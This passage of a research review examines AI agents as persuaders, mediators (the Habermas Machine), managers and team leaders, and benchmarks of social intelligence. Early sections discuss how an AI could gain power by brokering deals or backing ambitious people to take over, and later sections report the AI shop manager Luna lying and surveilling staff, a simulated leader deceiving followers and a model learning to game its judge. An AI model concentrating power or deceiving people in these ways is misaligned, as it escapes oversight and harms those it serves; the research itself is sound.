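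Binder's main example is Lyndon Johnson, who became Democratic leader in the US Senate when the post carried almost no formal authority. The two previous leaders had lost their Senate seats. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as tradable and persuaded senators to exchange them. He also learned who needed campaign money and who needed votes. Senators got what they wanted, and Johnson became very powerful even though many of them disliked and distrusted him.

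These deals can be good for each person but bad for the group. In an invented example, 1,000 people can each gain 1 from a deal with an AI system, but every deal makes the system more powerful, and each of the 1,000 people loses 0.01 as a result. Accepting leaves a person 0.99 better off than refusing, whatever the others do. If everyone accepts, though, each person gains 1 and loses 10. One person's refusal would make almost no difference to the system's power.

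Binder's case is stronger than one based on clever arguments, because it explains why people would keep coming back. It also gives understanding a larger role, since a broker has to know what people want, while a long list of facts may persuade someone without any insight into their views. The broker may not need much theory of mind, though, if people simply say what they want.

Johnson's career is weaker evidence that persuasive skill is enough. He held a recognised post, which gave senators a reason to bring him their requests and helped him deliver what he promised. Much of his influence was reward power. Binder also notes that senators knew favours might stop if they displeased him. Withdrawing favours could be a threat or just a poorer offer, depending on what he owed them. An AI system with nothing to offer and no way to make people keep their promises would find such deals much harder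 to make.

Competition could limit the system's power too, since rival brokers would have to offer better terms. But Binder doubts the competition would stay even. A system with slightly better information would make better deals, attract more people and learn more from them.

### Accountability and legitimacy

Persuading people doesn't give an agent the right to decide for them. An agent might convince a hospital board to close a ward, but the board still has to approve the plan and answer for the results. This gives its members a reason to check the advice. Accountability can also have the opposite effect. If every other hospital uses the same agent, a board member who wrongly overrules it may get more blame than one who goes along with it.

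Legitimate power comes from an office and the rules for filling it. Voters can remove a mayor, and a court can overturn the mayor's decisions. An agent that leads only by persuasion has no such office. Its leadership is fragile because people follow it voluntarily and can stop listening whenever they like.

An agent could get around this by working through people who already hold office. The essay *slightly super persuasion will do* argues that an AI system could support several ambitious people and concentrate on whichever made progress. It cites Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte as proof that one person can take over a country. It reports a friend's objection that there is something like an efficient market for power, in which people notice new tactics and resist them.

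The historical examples suggest that persuasion can help someone gain control of an army or a police force, after which they no longer need followers to be willing. The examples don't show that persuasion alone is enough, because all three men also relied on force. Supporting many candidates would improve the odds that one succeeds, but more people could then reveal the plan.

The people who direct a persuasive system may gain more power from it than the system does. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes Hackenburg and colleagues' concern that highly persuasive AI could consolidate influence among people who are already powerful. They also think that cheap, widely available persuasive AI could help small charities, grassroots campaigners and people without lawyers compete with richer opponents. Cheap access would help these groups less if their opponents could afford a better system, or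 owned the platform where everyone had to make their case.

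## Artificial agents as coordinators, mediators and team leaders

Researchers have so far given artificial agents much more modest roles than those of the leaders in these arguments. Some agents helped groups whose members didn't know an agent was present. Others openly gave advice, drafted agreements or managed people.

### Helpers behind the scenes

In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017), twenty people played a colouring game in which each held one place in a network. Each player chose green, orange or purple and could see only the colours of the players they were linked to. They had five minutes to reach a state in which no two linked players had the same colour, and their pay depended on how long they took.

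Everyone wanted the same outcome, but groups still got stuck. Suppose two linked players are both green, and each also has an orange neighbour and a purple one. Neither gains by switching, because either new colour clashes with another neighbour. Someone has to make a move that seems pointless given what they can see. If one of the two switches to orange, for example, the clash moves to the orange neighbour, who may be free to change.

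In some groups, three bots replaced three people. The bots chose whichever colour reduced their own clashes, except that some versions chose at random 10% or 30% of the time. The experiment placed the bots in positions with many neighbours, in positions with few neighbours, or at random. Only one of the nine combinations clearly helped, in which the bots chose at random 10% of the time and had the most neighbours. With these bots, 17 of 20 groups solved the puzzle, compared with 20 of 30 groups without bots, and the median time fell from 232 seconds to 103.

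The bots worked about as well in a further 20 groups whose players knew about them. This makes it less likely that the one success in nine was luck, and it means that the bots' influence did not depend on hiding them. The bots also influenced people who had no link to them, because the bots' neighbours began to play differently with everyone else. The most helpful bots were not the best liked, because players became less satisfied with their neighbours as the bots became more random.

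These bots had no information about anyone's beliefs or wishes. An agent can also help people cooperate by changing who interacts with whom. In Shirado and Christakis (2020), *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, bots that intervened in people's choice of partners raised cooperation from 60.4% to 79.4%. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, trained an agent to develop its own method of doing this.

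In one study, 16 players played a game of 15 rounds. In each round, a player could cooperate, paying 0.05 per neighbour to give each neighbour 0.10, or defect and pay nothing. A player whose four neighbours all cooperated would get 0.40 by defecting and 0.20 by cooperating. Between rounds, an artificial agent, which the researchers call a social planner, recommended links to make or break, and the players decided whether to accept. The agent had learned by trial and error on simulated players fitted to human data.

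| Planner | Players cooperating in the last round |
|---|---|
| Makes no recommendations | 42.8% |
| Recommends changes at random | 57.0% |
| Separates defectors from cooperators | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 77.7% |

About 70% of players cooperated at the start, and only the trained planner raised that rate. It nearly always recommended linking cooperators with each other and breaking links between defectors. In early rounds it also recommended linking defectors to cooperators, and later it recommended breaking more of those links. Defectors ended up with a few neighbours, nearly all of them cooperators. Defectors earned more than cooperators throughout, so money alone can't explain why people cooperated. McKee and colleagues suspect that fairness and conformity also played a part.

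The researchers wrote a simple rule that imitated the planner's pattern using only the players' latest choices and the round number. It did about as well as the planner, whose success therefore didn't require a complex model of each player. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), a simulation study, likewise reduces a trained planner to simple rules, here for sharing out resources.

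Players could reject any recommendation but couldn't opt out of having a planner. McKee and colleagues suggest offering that choice in future, and ask who should control such systems. Control matters because a planner that can build cooperative neighbourhoods could presumably also isolate people its owner dislikes.

### Advisers to rescue teams

In *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments*, Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2023) examined agents that openly advised people. Teams of three searched a collapsed building in a version of the video game Minecraft. Each team had a medic who could diagnose injuries, an engineer who could see which structures might fall, and a searcher with a sensor for finding victims. Each team also had one of six artificial advisers, all designed to base their advice on a model of what team members knew and wanted.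 The advisers sent 2,067 messages over 232 missions, or about nine per mission.

With one adviser, teams scored higher when more of its messages encouraged them to share information (a correlation of 0.54). With another, they scored higher when more of its messages advised people on using the skills of their role (0.68). Motivational messages were associated with worse results for three of the advisers, and for one of these the correlation with the score was −0.56. The most common motivational message, "Keep going! Do your best teamwork", was not specific to any team or situation.

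This evidence is weak. The reported significance levels imply that each correlation is based on only about 14 teams, and the researchers tested many correlations without correcting for the number of tests. An adviser may also have sent more encouragement to teams that were already struggling. Each type of message was measured as a share of the total, so a larger share of encouragement necessarily meant a smaller share of everything else.

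The study also can't show whether modelling people's minds helped, because every adviser was supposed to do it. An experiment could give half the teams advice based on their own members' knowledge and the other half advice meant for another team at the same stage. If both groups did equally well, the advisers' theory of mind would be adding little.

### The Habermas Machine

A mediator has to find words that people who disagree can all accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built one at Google DeepMind and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It works with groups of about five people, who discuss questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

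1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system holds a simulated election with those rankings.
4. People rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and people vote again.

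The voting method favours compromise. Suppose the second model predicts that two people prefer A, then C, then B; two prefer B, then C, then A; and one prefers C, then A, then B. C has the fewest first-place rankings, but three of the five people prefer it to A and three prefer it to B, so C wins. Tessler, Evans and colleagues report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that this simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly people endorsed the statements.

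To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. The mediators had some training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. Groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. No professional mediators took part, so the result doesn't show that the machine outperforms them. The human mediators also couldn't revise their statements after criticism, but the machine's statements in this comparison were unrevised too.

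Criticism improved the machine's statements. In three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. In another experiment, everyone wrote criticisms, but the machine used them in only some of the revisions. People ranked the revisions that used the criticisms higher, so their preference wasn't just due to the effort of writing them.

The process also changed people's opinions. The gap between a group's majority and minority on a question grew by about 8 percentage points, and in one set of groups unanimity rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement did not change in groups that only read and rated each other's opinions, so the statements seem to have had an effect beyond exposure to other views. Opinions also converged after rounds in which the human mediator's statement had won, so the effect may come more from this form of mediation than from the use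 of AI.

On average, 29% of a group held the minority view, and the machine's first drafts gave that view the same weight. After criticism, the weight rose to 36%. Even so, support for the majority view grew in about 30% of rounds, while support for the minority view grew in 20% to 26%.

Critics object more to the goal than to these numbers. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by the philosopher Alessandro Volpe that Habermas did not want discussion to aim at consensus, so optimising for agreement may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the tool gives people a secondary role in their own deliberation.

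Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a disagreement in terms everyone accepts as fair. This answers the objection about forced consensus better than the objection about people's role. Participants write alone and never answer each other, so one person's good argument reaches the rest of the group only if the machine includes it in a statement. The machine also doesn't check facts, so if five people share the same mistake, the statement they like best may repeat it.

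The mediator could also influence people in a way they would struggle to notice. When several drafts would be about equally popular, an operator could always choose the one closest to its own view, and the group would still approve it. The researchers found no sign that bias in their system explained the shifts in opinion, but that finding covers only one system, run by people who were looking for bias. In a later paper, Tessler and colleagues call for continuous monitoring to check that a mediator treats participants fairly.

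### Managers of people

So far, few controlled experiments have put an AI in charge of people, and the AI's role in them is narrow. *Gender bias in perception of human managers extends to AI managers* (Cui and Yasseri, 2026) randomly assigned teams of three to a human or an AI manager, presented as male, female or of unspecified gender. The manager picked the team's best performer. People's gender bias towards human managers carried over to AI managers. A follow-up, *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), varied the AI manager's appearance in a similar task. Teammates had to agree on who had committed a robbery, and the best player won £0.50.

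In both experiments, the manager's role was to judge the team's work. The experiments are good tests of how people react to an AI with a manager's title and a small prize to award, but they can't show whether an AI could help a team plan or settle a dispute.

An experiment on leading by example is more encouraging for artificial leaders, although it wasn't designed to test them. In *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026), each member of a four-player group had 10 tokens and could pay some into a pot, which grew by 60% and benefited everyone. Followers saw how much the leader had paid in and whether the leader had chosen that amount or been forced to pay it. Both people and language-model agents gave more when the leader had given more and, unexpectedly, when the leader had been forced to give.

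In Hermalin's theory, a leader's sacrifice persuades followers because the leader chose it, so they should learn nothing from a forced payment. The followers seem instead to have anchored their own contributions to the leader's. If so, an artificial leader could influence people by example even when its contribution costs it nothing, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

The most realistic case is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that the company Andon Labs put an AI agent called Luna in charge of in 2026. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated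 entry in an incident monitor, adds that Luna lied about what it had done in the shop, watched employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

Fortune (2026) reports that Luna's two full-time workers are formally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. They have an ordinary reason to do what their manager asks, so their obedience is weak evidence of whether people would follow Luna voluntarily. There is also only one shop and no human-run counterpart to compare it with, so it isn't possible to tell whether Luna's mistakes are worse than a new human manager's.

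### Reversing a test of human leaders

A better test of artificial leaders could borrow its design from research on human leaders. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) tested whether people who lead AI agents well also lead people well. In each group, a leader and three followers had to solve puzzles such as diagnosing a faulty machine. Each member had some of the clues, but not enough to solve the puzzle alone. The leader questioned the followers, then divided 100 points among five possible answers according to how likely each seemed.

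Each of 249 leaders worked with six randomly assigned human teams and solved six puzzles with AI followers. Before the group work, the researchers tested everyone's individual skills and used the results to predict each human team's score. A leader's contribution is the average difference between the actual and predicted scores. If three teams were predicted to score 40, 50 and 45 but scored 52, 58 and 55 under the same leader, that leader added an average of 10 points.

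Leaders made a large difference. Those one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the puzzles, while those one standard deviation below solved 10%. Leaders' scores with AI followers correlated at 0.67 with their scores in human teams. The researchers estimated the true correlation at 0.81 after correcting for the imprecision of measuring skill with only a handful of puzzles, which weakens correlations. It was still 0.69 after they removed the effect of individual skills such as reasoning and typing speed.

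Good leaders asked more questions, and their teams took more turns in conversation. The number of words leaders wrote made no difference, unlike in the persuasion experiments, where writing more seemed to be AI's main advantage. This makes sense because these leaders needed to gather information rather than deliver it. Leaders' skill at reading emotions correlated with their success at 0.45 in human teams and 0.37 with AI followers. Positive language was associated with success only in human teams.

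To reverse the design, researchers would keep the human followers and replace some of the leaders with artificial agents. They would assign each agent to many teams at random and calculate its contribution in the same way, alongside human leaders. A few changes would make the comparison fairer:

- The agent should solve similar puzzles alone beforehand, so that the researchers can separate its leadership from its skill at logic.
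- It should write at a human speed in some teams, so that fast writing alone can't explain its results.
- Some teams should know that their leader is an AI, and others should not.
- Followers should sometimes have a reason to hold back a clue, such as a bonus for being the only one who knows it.

The leaders in Weidmann and colleagues' study also made the final decision themselves, so they never had to convince anyone to accept it. A test of voluntary following should let each follower ignore the leader and give a separate final answer. Such a test could identify agents that collect clues well but fail to convince their followers.

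Researchers could save money by testing artificial leaders with AI followers, but the correlation of 0.81 comes from human leaders. An artificial leader might do well with AI followers just because they write in a similar way. Emotion also plays a weaker role in teams with AI followers, which is another reason to check the results with human followers.

### Leaders of artificial teams

In *Leadership as Coordination Control*, Kwak (2026) tested whether teams of three language-model agents benefit from direction. The agents first answered a question alone. Then they either discussed it freely or followed a controller, a set of rules based on a theory of leadership. One controller accepted answers that met a standard and sent the others back for revision. Another gave the team a shared goal and each agent a different line of inquiry. The third reopened the discussion when the agents disagreed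 and otherwise ended it.

Kwak tested each controller with 12 combinations of model and task, which gave 36 results. Only two were significantly better than a simple majority vote of the agents' first answers, and only one of those also beat free discussion. In that case, the controller that responded to disagreement reached 51.3% accuracy with Meta's Llama 4 Scout on questions about social norms, compared with 43.3% for free discussion.

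If *a* is the share of first majorities that are right, *b* the share of those that discussion spoils and *r* the share of wrong ones that it repairs, then

final accuracy = *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

In the successful case, *a* was about 0.43 and *r* was 0.285, which implies that the controller also changed just under a fifth of the right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy still rose because there were so many wrong answers to correct. If the first vote had been right 92% of the time, the same rates would have cut accuracy to about 77%. In practice, the controller did little damage on easier tasks because it mostly didn't intervene when there was agreement.

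Kwak concludes that direction helps when the first majority is unreliable, the team can find a better answer, and free discussion doesn't already find it. The evidence for when direction is unnecessary is fairly good, but the evidence for when it helps comes from one combination. The controllers also didn't have to persuade the agents, since the agents were following instructions.

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025), leaders had to influence the other players by talking. Five players, all run by Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, lived in a settlement on Mars. They could spend time maintaining it or collecting points for themselves, and everyone lost if it collapsed within nine rounds. The researchers gave each player a different degree of selfishness and made one of them leader.

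| Who knew about the leader | Settlements that survived |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 83% |
| Only the leader, who could tell the others | 67% |
| Everyone except the leader | 67% |

These figures are averages over the five possible leaders. Slumbers and colleagues take them as evidence that a recognised leader helps a group. But 81% of settlements survived in their earlier games with no leader, so an announced leader was hardly better than none, and the other arrangements were worse. Naming a leader also did little when all the followers knew but the leader didn't, so the role may help only when the leader uses it.

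Among language models playing assigned characters, settlements tended to survive more often under selfish leaders than generous ones. Generous players were already contributing close to their limit, so they had less left to add as leaders. One selfish leader told the others that "the Port's health comes first" while privately planning to contribute as little as possible. The followers were evidently persuaded by leaders who didn't act on their own words, but such models may be more trusting than people who can see that their leader isn't helping.

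### Information, position or title

The table gives the most likely source of influence in each role.

| Role | Main source of influence | What the agent used |
|---|---|---|
| Random bots | Position | Neighbours' colours |
| Link planner | Control over others' positions | Who cooperated, and the round |
| Rescue advisers | Information, if anything | A model of each member's knowledge and goals |
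| Habermas Machine | Information and position | Each person's views and predicted rankings |
| Shop manager | Title, backed by an employer | Unclear |

The evidence is strongest for position as a source of influence, because Shirado and Christakis placed identical bots at different points in the network and only the well-connected ones helped. The Habermas Machine also had a strong position, since it alone received everyone's opinions and it supplied everything the group read. But a poor mediator in the same position would have produced statements that people rejected. The Habermas Machine's advantage came from predicting what each person would accept, a limited form of understanding other minds that didn't require knowing why they would accept it.

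The evidence is weakest for giving an artificial agent a formal title such as leader or manager. The Mars simulations found little benefit over having no leader, and the experiments with AI managers measured how people saw the manager more than what the manager achieved. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, reports that people often cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial. However, *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that when people saw only their group's combined behaviour, their cooperation was predicted by that behaviour and not by the AI label. An artificial coordinator may therefore face less resistance when people judge it by how the whole group is doing than when they deal with it one to one.

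## Measuring social intelligence as a single capacity

A single score for social intelligence would help anyone choosing an agent to mediate a dispute or lead a team. Researchers have tried to produce one in two ways. Some decide in advance what socially intelligent behaviour consists of, score each part and add up the scores. Others define social intelligence as success in social situations, then look for the abilities that explain who succeeds.

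### Seven scores in one

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2023) took the first approach. It had language models act out scenes between two characters, each with a personality, a secret and a private goal. One character might want to sell an antique chair for $90 while the other wants to buy it for $80. The characters alternate for up to 20 turns, and on each turn they can speak, gesture, act or leave. Combining 90 scenarios with pairs drawn from 40 characters gave 450 tasks.

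People or GPT-4 then score each character on seven scales. The last column of the table shows how closely GPT-4's scores followed human ones when models played the characters.

| Scale | Range | GPT-4's average as a player | Correlation between GPT-4 and human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving the goal | 0 to 10 | 7.62 | 0.71 |
| Being believable | 0 to 10 | 9.28 | 0.45 |
| Learning something new | 0 to 10 | 3.73 | 0.33 |
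| Improving the relationship | −5 to 5 | 1.94 | 0.56 |
| Gaining money or goods | −5 to 5 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Keeping secrets | −10 to 0 | −0.14 | 0.22 |
| Following laws and social rules | −10 to 0 | −0.07 | 0.33 |

The overall score is the plain average of the scores on each scale, which for GPT-4 is 3.31 out of a possible 5.71. A point on one scale therefore counts the same as a point on any other. A seller who threatened the buyer might lose 4 points for breaking social rules, gain 3 for achieving the goal and 1 for the money, and end up with the same overall score as an honest seller.

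GPT-4 averaged 4.85 for achieving its goal with human partners on the 20 scenes it found hardest, while people averaged 5.95 with GPT-4 and 6.15 with each other. People also used fewer words per turn (17, compared with GPT-4's 45) and bargained better. Given a target price of $454, GPT-4 sometimes opened by offering that amount, whereas a human buyer opened at $400. But the scenes were chosen because GPT-4 did badly on them, which exaggerates its disadvantage, and the model dates from 2023.

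An agent's score also depends on its partner. In one scene, GPT-4 had to find out whether it and Llama 2 had a friend in common, and failed because Llama 2 kept ignoring the question. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) tested one trained agent with three partners. On the hard scenes, its goal score was 4.37 with one partner, 3.90 with another and 4.21 with a copy of itself. Many studies pair an agent only with copies of itself. *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025), for example, follows the usual practice of averaging the scores of two agents of the same kind. If the agents' goals conflict, that average can hide that one persuaded the other to give in.

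### When a model is the judge

GPT-4 was fairly good at judging whether a character achieved its goal, but poor at judging whether the character kept a secret. When its ratings differed from people's, they were usually higher.

A judge becomes less reliable when developers train agents on its scores. In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on conversations that GPT-4 had rated highly. By GPT-4's ratings, the trained model almost matched GPT-4 at achieving goals in hard scenes (5.71 against 5.89). Human judges gave the trained model 4.29 and GPT-4 5.25, a gap about five times as large. People also rated the trained model above its untrained version, so it had learned real social skills, but it had also partly learned to produce what GPT-4 rated highly. According to *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language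 Models* (2026), most methods for training social agents still rely on a model's judgement.

Newer judges have the same weakness. In *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), trained, paid annotators compared pairs of replies in everyday situations, such as a café meeting between a successful founder and a former colleague whose department is shrinking. They could prefer either reply, call both good or call both poor. On 152 cases that experts had labelled, another person chose the experts' verdict 84% of the time, while four recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose it 43% to 45% of the time.

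Model judges do much better when the result is clear. In *SocialGym*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) had language models play 22 social games and asked a model to score the players on SOTOPIA's scales. Its scores agreed with the game results in 92.5% of comparisons between players. This is probably because a game's transcript usually shows who won, whereas nothing in the café conversation settles whether the founder should mention work. Model judges therefore seem least useful in situations without a clear winner, which is where researchers need them most.

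*Social Arena* divides social intelligence into staying in character, working out what people think and feel, and choosing what to do. Six of the ten most common kinds of criticism concerned choosing what to do, and Wang and colleagues conclude that models are worse at acting than at understanding. This fits the results of *SimpleToM*, where models correctly identified what a character believed but often didn't use that information. But a count of criticisms is weaker evidence than a test score, because annotators may notice a clumsy reply more easily than a mistaken inference.

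### Forecasting a reaction and choosing a reply

*PERSO* tests the two abilities separately on real arguments. Zamani and colleagues collected 200 discussions from r/ChangeMyView, where people can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. Each discussion has an opening post and two replies from different people, only one of which earned a delta. In the behavioural task, a model must pick the successful reply. In the cognitive task, it is given the post and one reply, and must forecast the belief, emotion and intention that the original poster will express next. Guessing would score 50% on the behavioural task and 25% on the cognitive task, where each forecast has four options.

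The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the 15 models and settings tested.

| | Picking the reply | Belief | Emotion | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-397B, without extra reasoning | 76 | 81 | 41 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 83 | 59 | 81 |
| Gemma-27B | 71 | 60 | 26 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69 | 74 | 36 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62 | 80 | 40 | 75 |
| Best human score in each column | 75 | 85 | 65 | 85 |

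The human scores are only a rough guide. They come from three computer science students, who each judged 20 pairs of replies, so one more correct answer would have raised a score by 5 percentage points.

Zamani and colleagues argue that a model can be better than another at one of the two abilities without being better at both, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro forecast reactions better than DeepSeek-V3.2 but was worse at picking replies. The difference in picking replies was 14 discussions out of 200, which could easily be chance. The comparison between Gemma and Sonnet is better evidence. Gemma was about as good as Sonnet at picking the successful reply but far worse at forecasting, and its forecasts of emotion were little better than guesses.

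A model can pick the successful reply fairly often without taking the reader into account. Always choosing the longer reply would be right 65.5% of the time, more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro was. To check how much length mattered, the researchers removed the 33 discussions in which the successful reply was longest relative to its rival. The length rule would then score about 59%, while Qwen, the best model, still scored 71%, so it had learned more than a preference for length. Its choices might reflect what suits a particular reader or simply what makes an argument good. The task also doesn't require a model to write anything persuasive.

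### Rating agents by results

Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein (2026), in *Communicate-Predict-Act*, took the second approach. They define social intelligence as the ability to achieve objectives while communicating with others over time, in groups of different sizes where interests partly conflict. They tested eight language models in 928 matches of five games:

- In Coalition, players try to form a group and agree how to share what it earns.
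- In Scheduler, they have to agree on one option although each prefers a different one, and failing to agree is the worst result for everyone.
- In Tragedy of the Commons, they take from a shared resource that lasts only if they show restraint.
- In Survivor, they have lives and ammunition, and each tries to be the last one left.
- In HUPI, each tries to name the highest number that nobody else names.

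Every game had versions for two to five players. In each round, players first exchanged a few private messages in pairs, then each privately predicted what the others would do, and finally all chose their actions at the same time.

The researchers gave each model a rating like those used in chess. If two models have ratings *wᵢ* and *wⱼ*, the probability that the first does better is

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*wⱼ* − *wᵢ*)/400))

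GPT-5 scored highest, at 1603, and Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model scored lowest, at 1420. The formula gives GPT-5 a 74% chance of beating the Mistral model, which actually came out ahead about a quarter of the time.

Comparing only players in the same match would be unfair to a good cooperator whose partner ruined the game for both. The researchers therefore also compared what two models earned in separate matches of the same game against the same opponents.

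The AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well the ratings predicted results. It is the chance that the ratings gave the first player better odds in a randomly chosen comparison it won than in a randomly chosen comparison it lost. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The ratings scored 0.67.

Giving each model a separate rating for each game raised this only to 0.69, and describing models by up to seven separate abilities never raised it above 0.70. This is weak evidence for a single general capacity. With only eight models, there may be too little variety for separate abilities to show up. The capacity could also be general intelligence rather than anything social, but removing the communication stage greatly reduced the differences between models, which means much of the stronger models' advantage came from what they did with words.

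*SocialGym* gives more reason to doubt that one number is enough to describe a model's social intelligence. He et al. found that no model was best at every game. Qwen3-1.7B ranked last of ten models overall but first in three games, including one in which a sheriff decides whether to accept bribes or search merchants' bags.

### What predicted success

Shoresh and colleagues then scored how each agent behaved in each match and used these scores to predict who would do better.

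| Measure | How they scored it | Link with success |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | A model rated how far the agent's messages affected others' reasoning and actions | Among the strongest |
| Predictability | How accurately others predicted its actions | Among the strongest |
| Learning | A model rated whether its reasoning drew lessons from earlier rounds | Moderate |
| Assertiveness | How much its choices cost others | Moderate, but helpful in some games and harmful in others |
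| Planning | A model rated how far ahead its reasoning looked | Weak |
| "Theory of mind" | How accurately it predicted others' actions | Weak |
| Amenability | How far others' messages affected it | Negative |

Together, these measures achieved an AUC of 0.75, or 0.82 when their weights could vary between games. The test matches involved two models that were left out when the weights were fitted, so the measures weren't just identifying the strongest models.

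The comparison with 0.67 unfairly favours the behavioural measures, because a rating summarises how a model does across many matches, while the behavioural measures come from the same match whose result they predict. Some of them almost measure the result itself. In Tragedy of the Commons, for instance, assertiveness is the share of the resource an agent takes, which is also how it earns points. The measures are therefore more useful for explaining a finished match than for predicting the next one.

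### Why "theory of mind" came out weak

There are several reasons to be cautious about treating the low weight on theory of mind as direct evidence that influence doesn't depend much on understanding other minds. The same caution applies to Shoresh and colleagues' suggestion that it may be better to talk, influence events and adapt than to "overthink the situation".

Their measure covers only the prediction of actions. An agent could predict that a player will attack again simply because the player attacked last time. Such a prediction can be right without identifying the reason for the action, as with the two students at the station who took the bus for different reasons. The false-belief tests described earlier at least require a model to separate what someone believes from the facts.

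The scores for prediction and predictability also overlap. In a two-player match, one player's accuracy is by definition the other's predictability. If Ann predicts Bob correctly 80% of the time and he predicts her correctly 60% of the time, Ann is both the better predictor and the less predictable player. If Bob wins, the data can't show whether being predictable helped him or predicting well hurt Ann. Only the larger games can separate these effects. Influence and amenability overlap in the same way.

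Even in larger games, each weight describes how a measure correlates with the outcome when the other measures are held constant. Suppose an agent understands a partner's worry, writes a message that addresses it and wins the partner over. The agent scores high on influence, and once the statistical model accounts for that score, the agent's theory-of-mind score explains little more of the outcome. Theory of mind could then have a weight near zero even if it made the influence possible.

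The influence scores are uncertain. The judge, GPT-5 mini, saw the conversations, the other players' private reasoning and their decisions, and rated each agent's influence from 0 to 3. It might have credited a message because the listener mentioned it, even if the listener would have acted the same way without the message. When a second model repeated the ratings for influence, planning and learning, the two models gave the same score 54% of the time and were within a point 81% of the time. Two judges choosing scores at random would be within a point 62.5% of the time. The researchers had no human ratings for comparison.

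Finally, every agent had to predict the others before acting, so the study can't show how well an agent would do if it never considered them. Being predictable may also help an agent, by making it easier for partners to cooperate with it. In that case, its success would depend on its partners' understanding of it rather than its own understanding of them.

Other studies find a closer link between success and understanding. *LLM-Hanabi* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on hints. Models that were better at working out why a teammate had given a hint scored higher (a correlation of 0.76 across 14 models). The ability to predict how a teammate would interpret one's own hint was somewhat less correlated with score (0.58). In *SocialGym*, models' overall ratings correlated with their results on two tests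 of theory of mind (0.83 and 0.89).

These correlations have a similar problem, because stronger models tend to be better at everything. *SocialGym* ratings also had a correlation of 0.79 with a test of general knowledge, and ten models are too few to separate the two explanations. *LLM-Hanabi* again used a model to judge understanding. Understanding a hint evidently didn't guarantee good play, since one version of Llama scored 82 out of 100 for interpreting hints but only 7 out of 100 in the game, while a version of Qwen scored 73 and 20.

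An experiment could settle more than further correlations. Researchers could remove the prediction stage from a random half of the matches, or give half the agents true information about what their partners believe. If the better-informed agents were more influential, understanding would matter despite its low weight in this study. Researchers could also measure influence directly by replaying a round without a particular message and checking whether the listener's choice changes. The influence reward of Jaques and colleagues is based on the same comparison.

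### Cooperating with strangers

A model can cooperate well and still do worse than others. In *SocialGym*'s bargaining game, GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of the offers that gave it less than half of what was at stake. In daily life, taking 4 out of 10 is usually better than taking nothing, but it counts as a loss in a game that ranks players against each other. Shoresh and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing what each model earned in the same situation in separate matches.

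The Concordia Contest instead rewarded agents for finding gains that everyone could share. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) defines cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve such gains in many situations and with many partners. The 25 teams all used the same small language model, Google's Gemma 2, and wrote only the code that guided it, so richer teams could not win by using a better model.

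The contest had five settings: choosing a pub with friends, haggling over fruit, deciding whether to strike, forming an alliance between villages and playing games on a reality show. In some matches, copies of a team's agent made up most of the group, which tested whether they could keep cooperating when a few others might not. In the rest, the agent joined a majority of strangers and had to adapt to how they did things. The final tests used situations and partners the teams had not seen.

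On a scale from the worst possible result (0) to the best (1), agents averaged 0.43. Only five did significantly better than the organisers' simple comparison agent. Before the contest, the organisers labelled each setting with the abilities it seemed to need. Agents scored about 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a setting called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. In a statistical model based on these labels, persuasion was the main ability that separated the best agents from the comparison agent.

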